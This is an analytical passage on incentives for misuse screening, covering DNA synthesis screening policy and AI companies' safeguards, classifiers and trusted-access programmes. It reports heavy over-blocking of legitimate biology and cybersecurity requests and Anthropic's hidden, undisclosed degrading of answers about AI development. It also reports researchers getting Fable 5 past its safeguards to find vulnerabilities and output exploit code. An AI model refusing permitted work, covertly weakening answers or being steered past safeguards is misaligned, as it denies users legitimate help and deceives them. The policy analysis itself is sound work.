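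Insurers are leaving some of this risk to their customers. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses, written by the data company Verisk, that exclude injury and damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies. An insurer that excludes the risk has no reason to check whether a company screens. The exclusion does more to weaken screening incentives at a start-up with few assets than at a large AI company, which has plenty of its own to lose.

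### The White House's recommendations

In March 2026, the Trump administration urged Congress to avoid exposing AI companies to "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began by pressing AI developers to report incidents. In October the task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to Hoefer (2026), *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. It also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted in Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

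Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from the think tank CSIS, reports that in November the task force urged federal agencies to give companies at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" if they voluntarily report weaknesses and incidents in good faith. The task force argued that existing security standards may be out of date because AI has made attackers more capable. It also wanted operators of critical infrastructure to have stronger protection from punitive regulatory action.

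Accounts differ on who would receive leniency. In the CSIS version, it would go to companies that suffer AI-driven attacks. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) says it would go to AI companies whose models carry out the attacks. Leniency for victims would encourage them to report attacks, and would do little harm if they had taken reasonable care. AI companies might also report more if they were offered leniency, but they would lose one of their reasons to prevent attacks. Both versions are recommendations, and leniency from regulators would not by itself stop a victim from suing.

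The recommendations also came at an awkward time for reporting, because the US law that supports sharing information about cyberattacks was due to expire in December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*).

### Liability or regulation?

Supporters of liability argue that companies know more about their own products than regulators do. A regulator has to decide in advance what companies must check, and its rules may go out of date before it can change them. A company that expects to pay for any harm has a reason to look for new dangers itself. Shavell adds that regulation doesn't make a company pay for the harm that remains after it has followed the rules. In the earlier example, screening leaves a tenth of the risk, or €100,000 a year in expected harm. A company that only has to obey a screening rule can ignore that cost when it decides whether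 to stay in the business.

*Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) makes the related argument that American platforms' broad legal immunity is no longer economically justified, because platforms can profit from bad actors and now have automated tools to catch them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, has proposed strict liability for some AI development on the grounds that it is abnormally dangerous. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless.

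But these benefits all depend on tracing the harm to someone who can pay for it. Strict liability makes a case easier to win, but a small company still can't pay more than it has. For a rare catastrophe, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to make most small providers screen, and a fine for not screening works much better.

Liability is more likely to lead providers to screen when the harm is smaller and more common. Suppose a host's customers cause €1 million of fraud a year, investigators can trace 80 per cent of it to the host, and screening would prevent half. A host that had to pay for the traced fraud would save €400,000 a year by screening, twice the €200,000 that screening costs, and a company with €50 million in assets could easily pay the damages. But American law often protects hosts from liability in such cases.

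Shavell thought the remedies should be combined because each has flaws. For DNA companies, that could mean a screening rule enforced by inspectors, plus liability for companies large enough to pay. The rule would have to state clearly what counts as adequate screening, or companies that feared both inspectors and courts would refuse too many honest customers.

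## Can purchasing rules and mandates remove the disadvantage of screening?

A government that pays for research can make screening profitable without waiting for lawsuits. It can attach a purchase condition to its grants that requires recipients to buy only from providers that screen. A DNA company then has to screen to keep those buyers, and it no longer loses them to faster competitors that don't screen.

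### The 2024 framework and the long wait for its replacement

In April 2024, the Biden administration set a purchasing condition through the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) from OSTP, the White House's science office. Scientists with federal life-science funding were to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from companies that followed the framework. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) lists six duties for those companies: screen orders, check customers who order sequences of concern, report suspicious orders, keep records, protect their computer systems and attest that they do all this.

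The companies attested to their own compliance. In its three-sentence *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, Molecular Assemblies declares that it complies and promises to update the statement if anything changes. A careless company could publish the same statement and win the same customers without paying for proper checks, so self-attestation leaves careful companies at a disadvantage.

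The condition still changed some behaviour. The German provider, for example, upgraded its screening to keep customers seeking US grants. This is a single case, reported by people campaigning for a mandate, but it shows that an American purchase condition can influence a company in another country.

In January 2025 President Trump rescinded the order behind the framework. In May he signed a new order giving the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* notes that he also asked for enforcement mechanisms. EBRC (2025) recommended that grant recipients buy only from providers that had passed an outside assessment.

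The deadline passed without a new framework. In a June 2026 letter, more than 400 days after the order, Senator Jon Ossoff asked the science office whether one existed (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). The replacement appeared in November 2026, 15 months late. Until then, a company thinking of improving its screening could not know what standard it would have to meet.

### What the 2026 policy requires

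The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) replaces self-attestation with outside tests. Scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified "Adherent Suppliers". NTI and CITI Program describe the policy's main steps.

1. NIST writes the screening standards, maintains the list of sequences of concern and tests the screeners, which are the services that check orders.
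2. The supplier sends applicable orders of 50 letters or more to a screener that has passed. It also verifies its customers, reports flagged orders and keeps records for at least eight years.
3. HHS, working with the Department of Agriculture, publishes a list of the suppliers that qualify.
4. NIST tries to get dangerous orders past both screeners and suppliers.

The policy also requires new benchtop machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

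A university that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the federal government.

These penalties avoid two weaknesses of lawsuits against small DNA companies. A university has much more to lose than a small supplier, and its purchase records can reveal a violation even if nobody has misused the DNA. If an unlisted supplier sells a gene for $20 less than a listed one, but buying it carries even a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing the university $5 million in grants, the expected loss is $50, which is more than the $20 saved. A university may find it simplest to block unlisted suppliers for all its laboratories, including those with private funding.

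The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, and the policy will be in full force in October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises reactions that *Science* collected from American biosecurity experts. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was not sure NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time. The policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funding. If NIST has verified only a few screeners by the deadline, suppliers will have little choice about which to use or what to pay.

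A future president could also revise the policy, since it is not a law. Suppose certification costs a small supplier $100,000 to set up and then brings in $40,000 a year, so the supplier needs two and a half years to recover its money. If it expects the next president to drop the policy in January 2029, it can count on only about 15 months of extra business, worth $50,000, and has no reason to apply.

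### Why some suppliers still gain nothing

The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI notes that the policy "encourages" suppliers to screen all orders but provides no way to enforce this.

A hypothetical DNA supplier makes $150,000 a year in profit from laboratories with federal grants. Certification and checks on those laboratories' orders would cost $60,000, so the supplier gets certified to keep their business. Screening its private customers too would cost $15,000 in checks and $25,000 in lost profit from customers who leave. The supplier would get nothing under the policy in return for this $40,000, so it will screen everyone only if running two separate ordering procedures would cost more than that. Two procedures might cost more, since many DNA companies already use a single one for domestic and foreign orders.

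The second supplier has only private customers, none of whom needs to buy from an Adherent Supplier. If it pays $80,000 a year for certification and screening, it loses the full $80,000. It may even profit from staying out, because private customers who dislike the first supplier's questions can switch to it.

Someone planning an attack is unlikely to be using federal research funds, so the policy protects the public mainly when suppliers also screen the customers it doesn't cover. Kevin Esvelt of MIT told *Science* that he hoped the policy would push companies to do so.

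Esvelt also warned that someone could buy many pieces shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed to the benchtop machines that laboratories already own. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back or exchange them but doesn't require them to. She added that there are many ways to modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

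### Three options for the EU

RAND Europe estimated what the EU would gain from a voluntary code, a purchase condition or a mandate. The purchase condition would apply to EU research grants and some public procurement. The mandate would bind DNA companies and the scientists who buy from them, including those who order from abroad.

The calculation starts with the yearly chance of four kinds of disaster: a pandemic, a smaller outbreak that spreads between countries, serious damage to farming, and a local attack or accident. RAND Europe multiplied each chance by the cost of the harm, then estimated how much of the risk came from DNA orders in the EU and how much of that each option would remove. Finally, it subtracted the costs of screening, including lost research.

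Some attackers in the model know nothing about screening and choose a company at random. The others first look for a European company that doesn't screen, then try to import the DNA, then split the order into short pieces, and give up if all three fail. About half of the risk comes from accidents rather than attacks. Screening prevents almost none of the accidents in laboratories approved to handle dangerous pathogens, because those laboratories would pass the checks.

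RAND Europe ran the calculation 1,000 times, each time drawing new values for more than 200 uncertain inputs. The table gives averages over ten years, except in the last row. The ranges in brackets run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results.

| | Voluntary code | Purchase condition | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks stopped | 1% (0 to 3%) | 6% (2 to 11%) | 35% (23 to 49%) |
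| Yearly cost | €38 million | €140 million | €660 million |
| Yearly benefit | €180 million | €920 million | €4.1 billion |
| Yearly net benefit | €140 million (−€40 million to €720 million) | €780 million (−€70 million to €3.25 billion) | €3.5 billion (−€400 million to €14 billion) |
| Net benefit in 2036 | €190 million | €1.1 billion | €4.6 billion |

RAND Europe's summary presents net benefits of €193 million, €1.1 billion and €4.6 billion as annual averages, but its detailed tables show that these are the figures for 2036, when RAND Europe expects the market to be larger. The ten-year averages are about a quarter to a third lower.

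The purchase condition stops few attacks because an attacker can still buy from a European company that doesn't sell to grant holders. A mandate blocks most of these purchases, so its benefits are much larger. Even with a mandate, about two-thirds of attacks succeed, mostly with DNA from foreign suppliers. The mandate also prevents accidents in laboratories that should not have had the material, and preventing them accounts for over 40 per cent of its benefit.

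The mandate has a larger net benefit than the purchase condition, although it returns about €6 for each euro it costs and the purchase condition returns about €7. Moving from the purchase condition to the mandate adds €520 million in costs and about €3.2 billion in benefits, or about €6 for each extra euro.

The estimate for the purchase condition may not apply to the United States. The EU condition would not cover grants from national governments, which pay for much of Europe's public research. The American policy covers all federal life-science funding, so it probably reaches a larger share of the market.

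### How much depends on the risk of a pandemic?

Most of the estimated benefit comes from preventing pandemics. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of a biological event about as harmful as COVID-19 at 1.5 per cent a year. RAND Europe used 1 per cent for 2027 and assumed the risk would grow with the DNA market. It estimated such an event would cost the EU between €12 trillion and €28 trillion.

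The harm is so large that screening would be worthwhile even if it prevented very little of it. If a pandemic costs €20 trillion, a benefit of €4.1 billion a year equals preventing one pandemic in about 5,000 years. Nobody could check that from experience, and in a typical year the EU would pay for screening without seeing any benefit.

The ranges are wide because the results depend heavily on the pandemic risk drawn in each run. A few runs with a high risk pull up the average. About 7 per cent of runs produced a net loss, mostly because they drew a low risk.

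RAND Europe calculates that a mandate would stop being worthwhile in 2036 if the yearly pandemic risk assumed for 2027 were below 0.06 per cent, about a seventeenth of its own assumption. But its tables show benefits of €5.5 billion in 2036 against costs of €980 million, and the benefits are almost proportional to the assumed risk. On those figures, the mandate would break even at a higher risk, between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, and RAND Europe does not explain the difference.

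Even at the higher threshold, the case for a mandate fails only if the assumed risk is more than five times too high. The experts could have overestimated it by that much, because they had no record of such events to work from. The case is therefore strong if their forecasts are roughly right, which the calculation can't confirm.

The mandate would also be worthwhile even if only 20 per cent complied, or if 11 per cent of EU research stopped or moved abroad. RAND Europe expects EU research to fall by only 0.6 per cent.

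### Which mandates are under discussion?

The US Congress has two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Senate bill in February 2026 to make DNA synthesis companies screen both orders and customers. By mid-November, the sponsors had not agreed on a single text. NTI wants them to agree on one and pass it early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce them.

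NTI wants the final law to cover every DNA company, reseller and machine manufacturer, whether or not its customers receive federal money. The Commerce Department would write binding rules within a year and review them every two years, and NIST would test screeners with AI-designed sequences. Such a law would close the gap for suppliers with only private customers and be harder for a new president to undo.

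The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of the EU Biotech Act. The act would apply in every member state without each one having to pass its own version. When RAND Europe published its study in 2026, negotiators had yet to settle whom the act would cover and how governments would enforce it.

Britain published screening guidance in October 2024 but did not make it compulsory. New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill, which includes a screening mandate, had reached its second reading.

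A mandate also has to be obeyed and enforced. Binance went years without obeying a clear legal duty to check its customers. The EU requires sellers of chemicals that could be used in homemade explosives to verify customers, keep records for 18 months and report suspicious purchases. Evaluations of an earlier version of these rules found that some sellers did not know about them, that some countries enforced them more strictly than others and that online sales were hard to control. DNA companies also sell online and across borders, so a screening mandate could have the same problems.

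Voluntary codes have had less effect. In 2008 the European Commission recommended a code of conduct for nanotechnology research. Many member states mentioned the code's principles in their strategies, but none made it binding.

### Why do companies ask for a mandate?

Most of the DNA companies that RAND Europe interviewed wanted screening to be mandatory, saying they could not compete with businesses that didn't screen or that ignored the results. In June 2026 leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter asking Congress for a mandate, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped to organise the letter. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed. A mandate would cost their companies little, because DNA companies would pay for the checks, and they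 would benefit if fewer people could turn a model's advice into a weapon.

A company that already screens has less to lose from a mandate than one that doesn't. Suppose it spends €50,000 a year on screening and loses €120,000 in profit to competitors that skip the checks. A mandate that everyone obeys would restore that profit. But if the indirect costs of a legal duty are one to three times the direct costs, the range RAND Europe gives, they would add €50,000 to €150,000. The company would gain €70,000 a year if the paperwork is light and lose €30,000 if it is heavy.

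A company that asks for a mandate therefore probably expects little paperwork, or wants another benefit, such as a clear standard or protection from a scandal that would hurt the whole industry. It may also hope to influence the rules.

The interviews don't show how many sales these companies lose by screening. Some thought screening had not affected their business, and one explanation was that a company with many customers would not notice losing a few. Those interviewed also included IGSC members, who already screen. Companies that don't screen may view a mandate differently, because it would add to their costs and remove their advantage.

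### Would large companies gain at small ones' expense?

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules for their own benefit instead of the public's. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists it among the risks of American screening policy. The worry is reasonable because the market is concentrated. RAND Europe cites an estimate that five companies, all IGSC members, earn 45 to 50 per cent of the world's gene synthesis revenue.

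A mandate favours large companies if it brings high fixed costs, such as the salary of an in-house expert. Some providers that supported a mandate told RAND Europe that smaller companies might need help at first.

RAND Europe's model suggests that fixed costs matter less than the cost of checking each order. The inputs that most affect the mandate's total cost include the share of orders that companies flag and the minutes staff spend on each customer, while the fixed cost per company is not in the top ten. Checking costs grow with the number of orders, so a small company would pay less in total than a large one. But this result reflects RAND Europe's assumptions, and RAND Europe didn't compare the accounts of large and small companies.

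The American policy lets suppliers meet its requirements jointly with outside vendors, so a small company can avoid some of the fixed costs of building its own screening system. The policy may still hurt small companies if NIST doesn't verify a free or cheap screener before October 2027.

Large companies could also use their influence to weaken the rules, much as GeneArt and DNA2.0 proposed a weaker industry standard in 2009. Companies that RAND Europe interviewed worried that screening shorter sequences would flag and delay more harmless orders. That commercial concern is fair, but a higher minimum length for screening would make it easier to assemble a dangerous gene from unscreened pieces. Having NIST write the standards reduces the companies' control over such decisions, though NIST will still need their technical advice.

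Companies support mandates because they already pay for screening and want their rivals to pay too. The evidence doesn't show that they want to drive out small competitors. Nobody can yet measure the effect of mandates on small companies, because neither the American bills nor the EU act is in force.

### Moving abroad

Stricter rules can lead customers to move their business to providers or countries with weaker rules, which is called regulatory arbitrage. Some companies that RAND Europe interviewed feared that customers would turn to illegal suppliers or buy their own benchtop machines. Most honest laboratories have little reason to switch, since DNA is a tiny part of their budgets. However, RAND Europe's low estimate of lost research is uncertain because it relies partly on interviews.

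The risk for DNA companies depends on whether the rule covers sellers or buyers. If a country regulates only companies on its own territory, foreign competitors can sell to its laboratories without screening. A rule for buyers also covers imports. An American DNA company can't escape the November 2026 policy by moving abroad, because scientists with federal grants still can't buy from it unless it is certified. RAND Europe's version of an EU mandate would also penalise scientists who order from foreign companies that don't screen.

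Access to a large market can therefore make companies screen in countries that don't require it. Hopkins argues that American requirements may spread screening around the world through economic incentives, without a treaty. The German provider's new tool is an early example. A foreign supplier could still screen only its American orders, but RAND Europe notes that international suppliers often use the same procedure for all their customers.

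RAND Europe estimates that the EU's average net benefit from a screening mandate would rise from €3.5 billion to €5.4 billion a year if the mandate also led suppliers to screen customers elsewhere. It calls this scenario plausible but warns that the gain would be smaller if companies moved or only partly complied. A British study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, whose model RAND Europe adapted, found that Britain's net benefit from a mandate would be six times as high if screening also improved worldwide.

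Purchasing rules and mandates put pressure only on companies that want American or European customers. A supplier that sells only in a country without screening rules loses nothing by ignoring American and European ones. An attacker in that country could still order from that supplier.

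## What do AI companies screen, and what do they gain or lose by it?

A DNA company's software flags a few orders in a hundred, and a person decides what to do about them. AI companies receive too many requests for that, so their software usually makes the decision as well. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026, are a well-documented example. They are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had the stricter safeguards, while Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity.

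### What the companies check

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several safeguards that work together. The company trains the model to decline dangerous requests, and classifiers check requests and answers in real time and block those that look harmful. Anthropic also reviews past use for patterns of misuse, and at launch it required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days for purposes like this.

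When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and a less capable Anthropic model answers instead. A false positive therefore harms the customer less than an outright refusal would. A DNA company has no similar substitute to offer a vaccine researcher whose order it wrongly refuses.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic blocks requests that could help either an attacker or a defender. It also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In biology, it blocked almost every question at launch, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

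Professionals who need the blocked capabilities can apply for trusted access, meaning capabilities that a company offers to verified customers but not to the general public. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the next version, describes two such programmes. The Cyber Verification Program is for people who defend computer systems. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, relaxes the biology checks for professional researchers and leaves the other safeguards in place. When Fable 5.1 came out, only US organisations could use its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1.

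OpenAI uses a similar mixture. In February 2026 it opened a programme that gives cybersecurity specialists wider access once they verify their identity. It also closes accounts, as it did with the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account months before the shooting.

Google keeps developers' prompts and answers so that it can look for abuse, and in 2025 its terms set this period at 55 days. It is also working with Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft on a common scale for rating how serious a "jailbreak" is, which is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. In the draft scale, the rating depends on how much the technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it would help with, and how easily people could find and use it.

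Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, screens less. It releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so it can't check who uses the downloaded copies or what they ask.

### What the checks cost

In January 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported that an early set of classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run a model. A year later they reported a design that added about 1 per cent. If a company spends 50 cents on computing for each dollar of sales, the early design would cost it about 12 cents per dollar of sales and the later one half a cent. Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects, so these figures may not apply to them.

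The work that screening blocks is probably a greater loss than the computing it uses. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95 per cent of Fable 5 sessions had no requests passed to the weaker model. But that figure covers all users, and the effect on each depended on what they asked. A virologist could hardly use the model for work, even if a lawyer might never notice the biology classifier.

In independent tests, Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and ranked second. When the testers counted its refusals as failures, it fell to 55.56 per cent and 94th place, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. The safeguards must have stopped it on roughly two questions in five. The lower score exaggerates the practical loss, because an ordinary user would have got an answer from the weaker model.

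Another test, Agents' Last Exam, did include the weaker model's answers. Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it handled itself, and the weaker model passed 17.6 per cent of the rest. The combined score was 22.0 per cent, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15 per cent of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 24.0 per cent, higher than Fable 5 even on the tasks Fable 5 handled itself. The safeguards widened the gap, and a customer choosing between the two models may look only at the final score.

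Anthropic has since narrowed the checks. In August 2026 it rewrote the biology classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new version sent about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Most of the reduction was in everyday health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so the change did little for professional biologists.

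With Fable 5.1, programmers could expect about 60 per cent fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity checks. Anthropic also began to let the public use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them, so the reduction doesn't mean that the classifier became 60 per cent more accurate.

Staff are another large cost. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic took people from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company later moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Only some of these people work on screening. But most of the first group came from teams that train and run the models, so the company also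 gives up whatever they would have built there. Anthropic doesn't say in its three announcements how many people review flagged accounts.

They also don't say how many customers left for companies with looser checks, although Anthropic evidently worried about this. It presented Fable 5.1 as a response to customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Anthropic and more than 100 customers had designed a system in which a business stores its data on cloud servers the business controls and normally does any human review itself. Until that system was ready, Anthropic let eligible businesses use the model without retaining any of their data.

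Anthropic says the new system will still be state-of-the-art at preventing misuse. That may be true of the automatic checks, but the human review seems weaker, since a bank that finds an employee misusing the model may prefer to deal with it quietly. By contrast, DNA companies don't let customers such as universities review their own flagged orders.

### What a company gains by checking

AI companies have a strong private reason to stop distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers to large numbers of requests. Anthropic says distillers often work on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts. Fable 5's classifiers screened for such attempts, and Fable 5.1 added further protection.

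Anthropic calls distillation a safety risk because someone could release the copied model without adequate safeguards. A developer also loses sales when a rival copies its model, so even a company that cared only about profit would look for fake accounts and bulk requests. The same checks may catch some people who want to do harm, just as a DNA company's export checks can catch dangerous domestic orders.

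Account checks should also reduce card fraud and account resale. Neither Anthropic's announcements nor the news reports about them give a figure for this benefit, so we can't say how much of the cost of the checks it covers.

A company can also use safeguards against its competitors in ways that customers dislike. At launch, Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models and did not tell users when the limits applied. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The company argued that they would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". After complaints, it made the limits visible and apologised, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

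Few users can have encountered these limits, but hiding them affects everyone's trust. A researcher who gets a poor result can't tell whether the problem was too hard or the model was one that sometimes gives deliberately weaker answers without notice. The notice also has a drawback for Anthropic, because people testing the safeguards learn from it that they have hit one.

Trusted access brings in revenue more directly. Anthropic can charge a drug company for work it would otherwise have to refuse, if it can confirm who the customer is. Customer screening therefore recovers some of the sales lost to request screening. The gain is largest when the public checks are strictest, so a company with a good verification programme has less commercial reason to make its public classifiers more precise.

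### Government pressure

On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. It had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The public couldn't use Fable 5 again until 1 July.

Better customer screening would have let Anthropic keep selling to Americans. But the company would have needed proof of nationality from every user, including each business customer's employees, and many would have resented the request. Vetted customers got their access back a little sooner. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls on Fable 5.

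The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then tested other models. Several weaker ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

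Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the original problem, though it says government researchers who tested its safeguards agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is right, the new classifier gave customers more false positives and very little extra security, and its main benefit was helping to satisfy the government.

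OpenAI was more careful two weeks later. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it began with "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". OpenAI's cooperation was formally voluntary, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

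Such pressure can outweigh most other incentives. In an invented example, a company earns $30 million a day from a model, and a government order would stop sales for 19 days, costing it $570 million. If stricter checks lower the chance of an order from 5 to 3 per cent, they save the company an expected $11.4 million. The small DNA company in the earlier example gained only $25 a year in reduced liability. A government can suspend a model without waiting for anyone to be harmed or win a lawsuit.

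This incentive works only if careful companies are less likely to receive an order, and the June case gives reason to doubt that they are. Anthropic had applied the strongest safeguards it had ever used and still lost access to its customers. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because the government used neither a formal testing process nor an agreed threshold for danger. It adds that the administration's poor relations with Anthropic make the motive hard to judge. The Defense Department had been trying since February to designate the company a "supply chain risk".

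The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that a president who can decide in secret which models companies may release could reward friends and punish enemies. A company might then gain more from political loyalty than from better classifiers.

The administration reportedly finished its framework for advanced models in August, but the framework doesn't settle the matter. Conner (2026), who also wrote the think tank's piece, notes in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that the government has not published it and that outsiders don't know which models it covers. DNA companies complained of a similar uncertainty. An AI company that can't read the standard has reason to block too much, because the government has punished a suspected gap in safeguards, while nobody punishes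 companies for refusing legitimate requests.

The framework also leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The pressure therefore falls mainly on American companies that already control access to their models. Anthropic found that an open Chinese model could do what the government had objected to, but the government cannot act on that finding under the framework.

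Anthropic introduced a new classifier to improve its relations with the government. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". The cooperation has benefited Anthropic commercially, since its biology access programme is a joint project with the government.

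### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Several AI companies have safety rules that let them relax their safeguards if a competitor does without them. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

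Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold of dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because doing so would then add little to the risk. It would have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind said more generally in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Companies often revise these documents.

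Such clauses are arguably sensible. If a dangerous user can get the same help elsewhere, a strict company loses honest customers and protects hardly anyone. Under commercial pressure, managers might also break a promise to keep every safeguard no matter what. If the company publishes an exception instead, outsiders can at least tell when it is using it.

The less charitable reading is that they formally allow free riding. Each company can cite the least careful one to justify relaxing its own safeguards, which then gives the next company an excuse to do the same. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival slows this down but doesn't prevent it. If one company's safeguards scored 20 out of 100, another could drop from 90 to 21 and still be more protective, though OpenAI's condition about overall risk might rule out such a large drop.

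Which reading is right depends partly on what people do after a refusal. Suppose that three AI companies are equally capable, that any company that screens detects 90 per cent of dangerous requests, and that a dangerous user picks a company at random for each attempt. The simplified model used earlier for DNA orders then gives these chances that the user eventually gets help.

| Companies that screen | Refusals never stop the user | Half of refusals stop the user for good |
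|---|---|---|
| All three | 100% | 18% |
| Two | 100% | 57% |
| One | 100% | 82% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

The second company to drop its safeguards does no extra harm in the first column, which is the assumption behind the clauses, but raises the user's chance from 57 to 82 per cent in the other. The first column is more realistic if everyone knows which company has stopped screening, because a dangerous user would go straight to that company. A company can only tell that a rival has relaxed its safeguards from some public sign, and attackers can look for the same sign.

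The clauses also assume that the competing models are equally capable. Anthropic made the same kind of argument in June when it pointed out that weaker models could already do what the Amazon researchers had reported. But it tightened its safeguards instead of relaxing them. At least in that case, the government's wishes mattered more than what a rival's model could do.

### Anthropic's pause on new releases

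In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had recently "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its classifiers for detecting misuse. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause had already delayed some launches. In the quoted passage, Amodei set no end date and did not make the pause depend on what rivals do.

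In the same essay, Amodei also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. This delay is separate from the release pause, though CyberScoop's article conflates the two. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the training delay is meant to improve security and alignment. The release pause instead concerns the checks on what customers ask for.

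Anthropic had faced a similar choice before releasing Fable 5. Its biology classifier wasn't precise enough, and waiting for a better one would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so the company released the model with very broad checks and accepted the false positives. By November it preferred to wait. Broad checks work only if they reliably catch the dangerous requests along with the harmless ones, so a more capable model may leave a company with no safe way to release early.

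The pause costs Anthropic more if competitors don't also pause. Customers who want a newer model can go to OpenAI or Google, and the public gains little if dangerous users can go there too. A company that pauses general release can still sell to vetted customers, which would recover part of the lost revenue. The passage CyberScoop quotes calls the delays "costly" but gives no figure.

Amodei admits that commercial incentives can work against safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns of a "race to the bottom" and says that Anthropic wants companies to compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how this is supposed to work. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.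 He sometimes sees the same effect with customers and the media.

The mechanism is plausible, because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. It resembles AstraZeneca's demand that its DNA suppliers screen, except that the pressure comes from employees instead of buyers. However, the evidence is one chief executive's account of his own recruits. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that applicants may praise the company's safety practices to seem a good fit, even if they don't care about them. Other companies would then overestimate how much these practices matter to recruits, though he thinks the effects are usually good.

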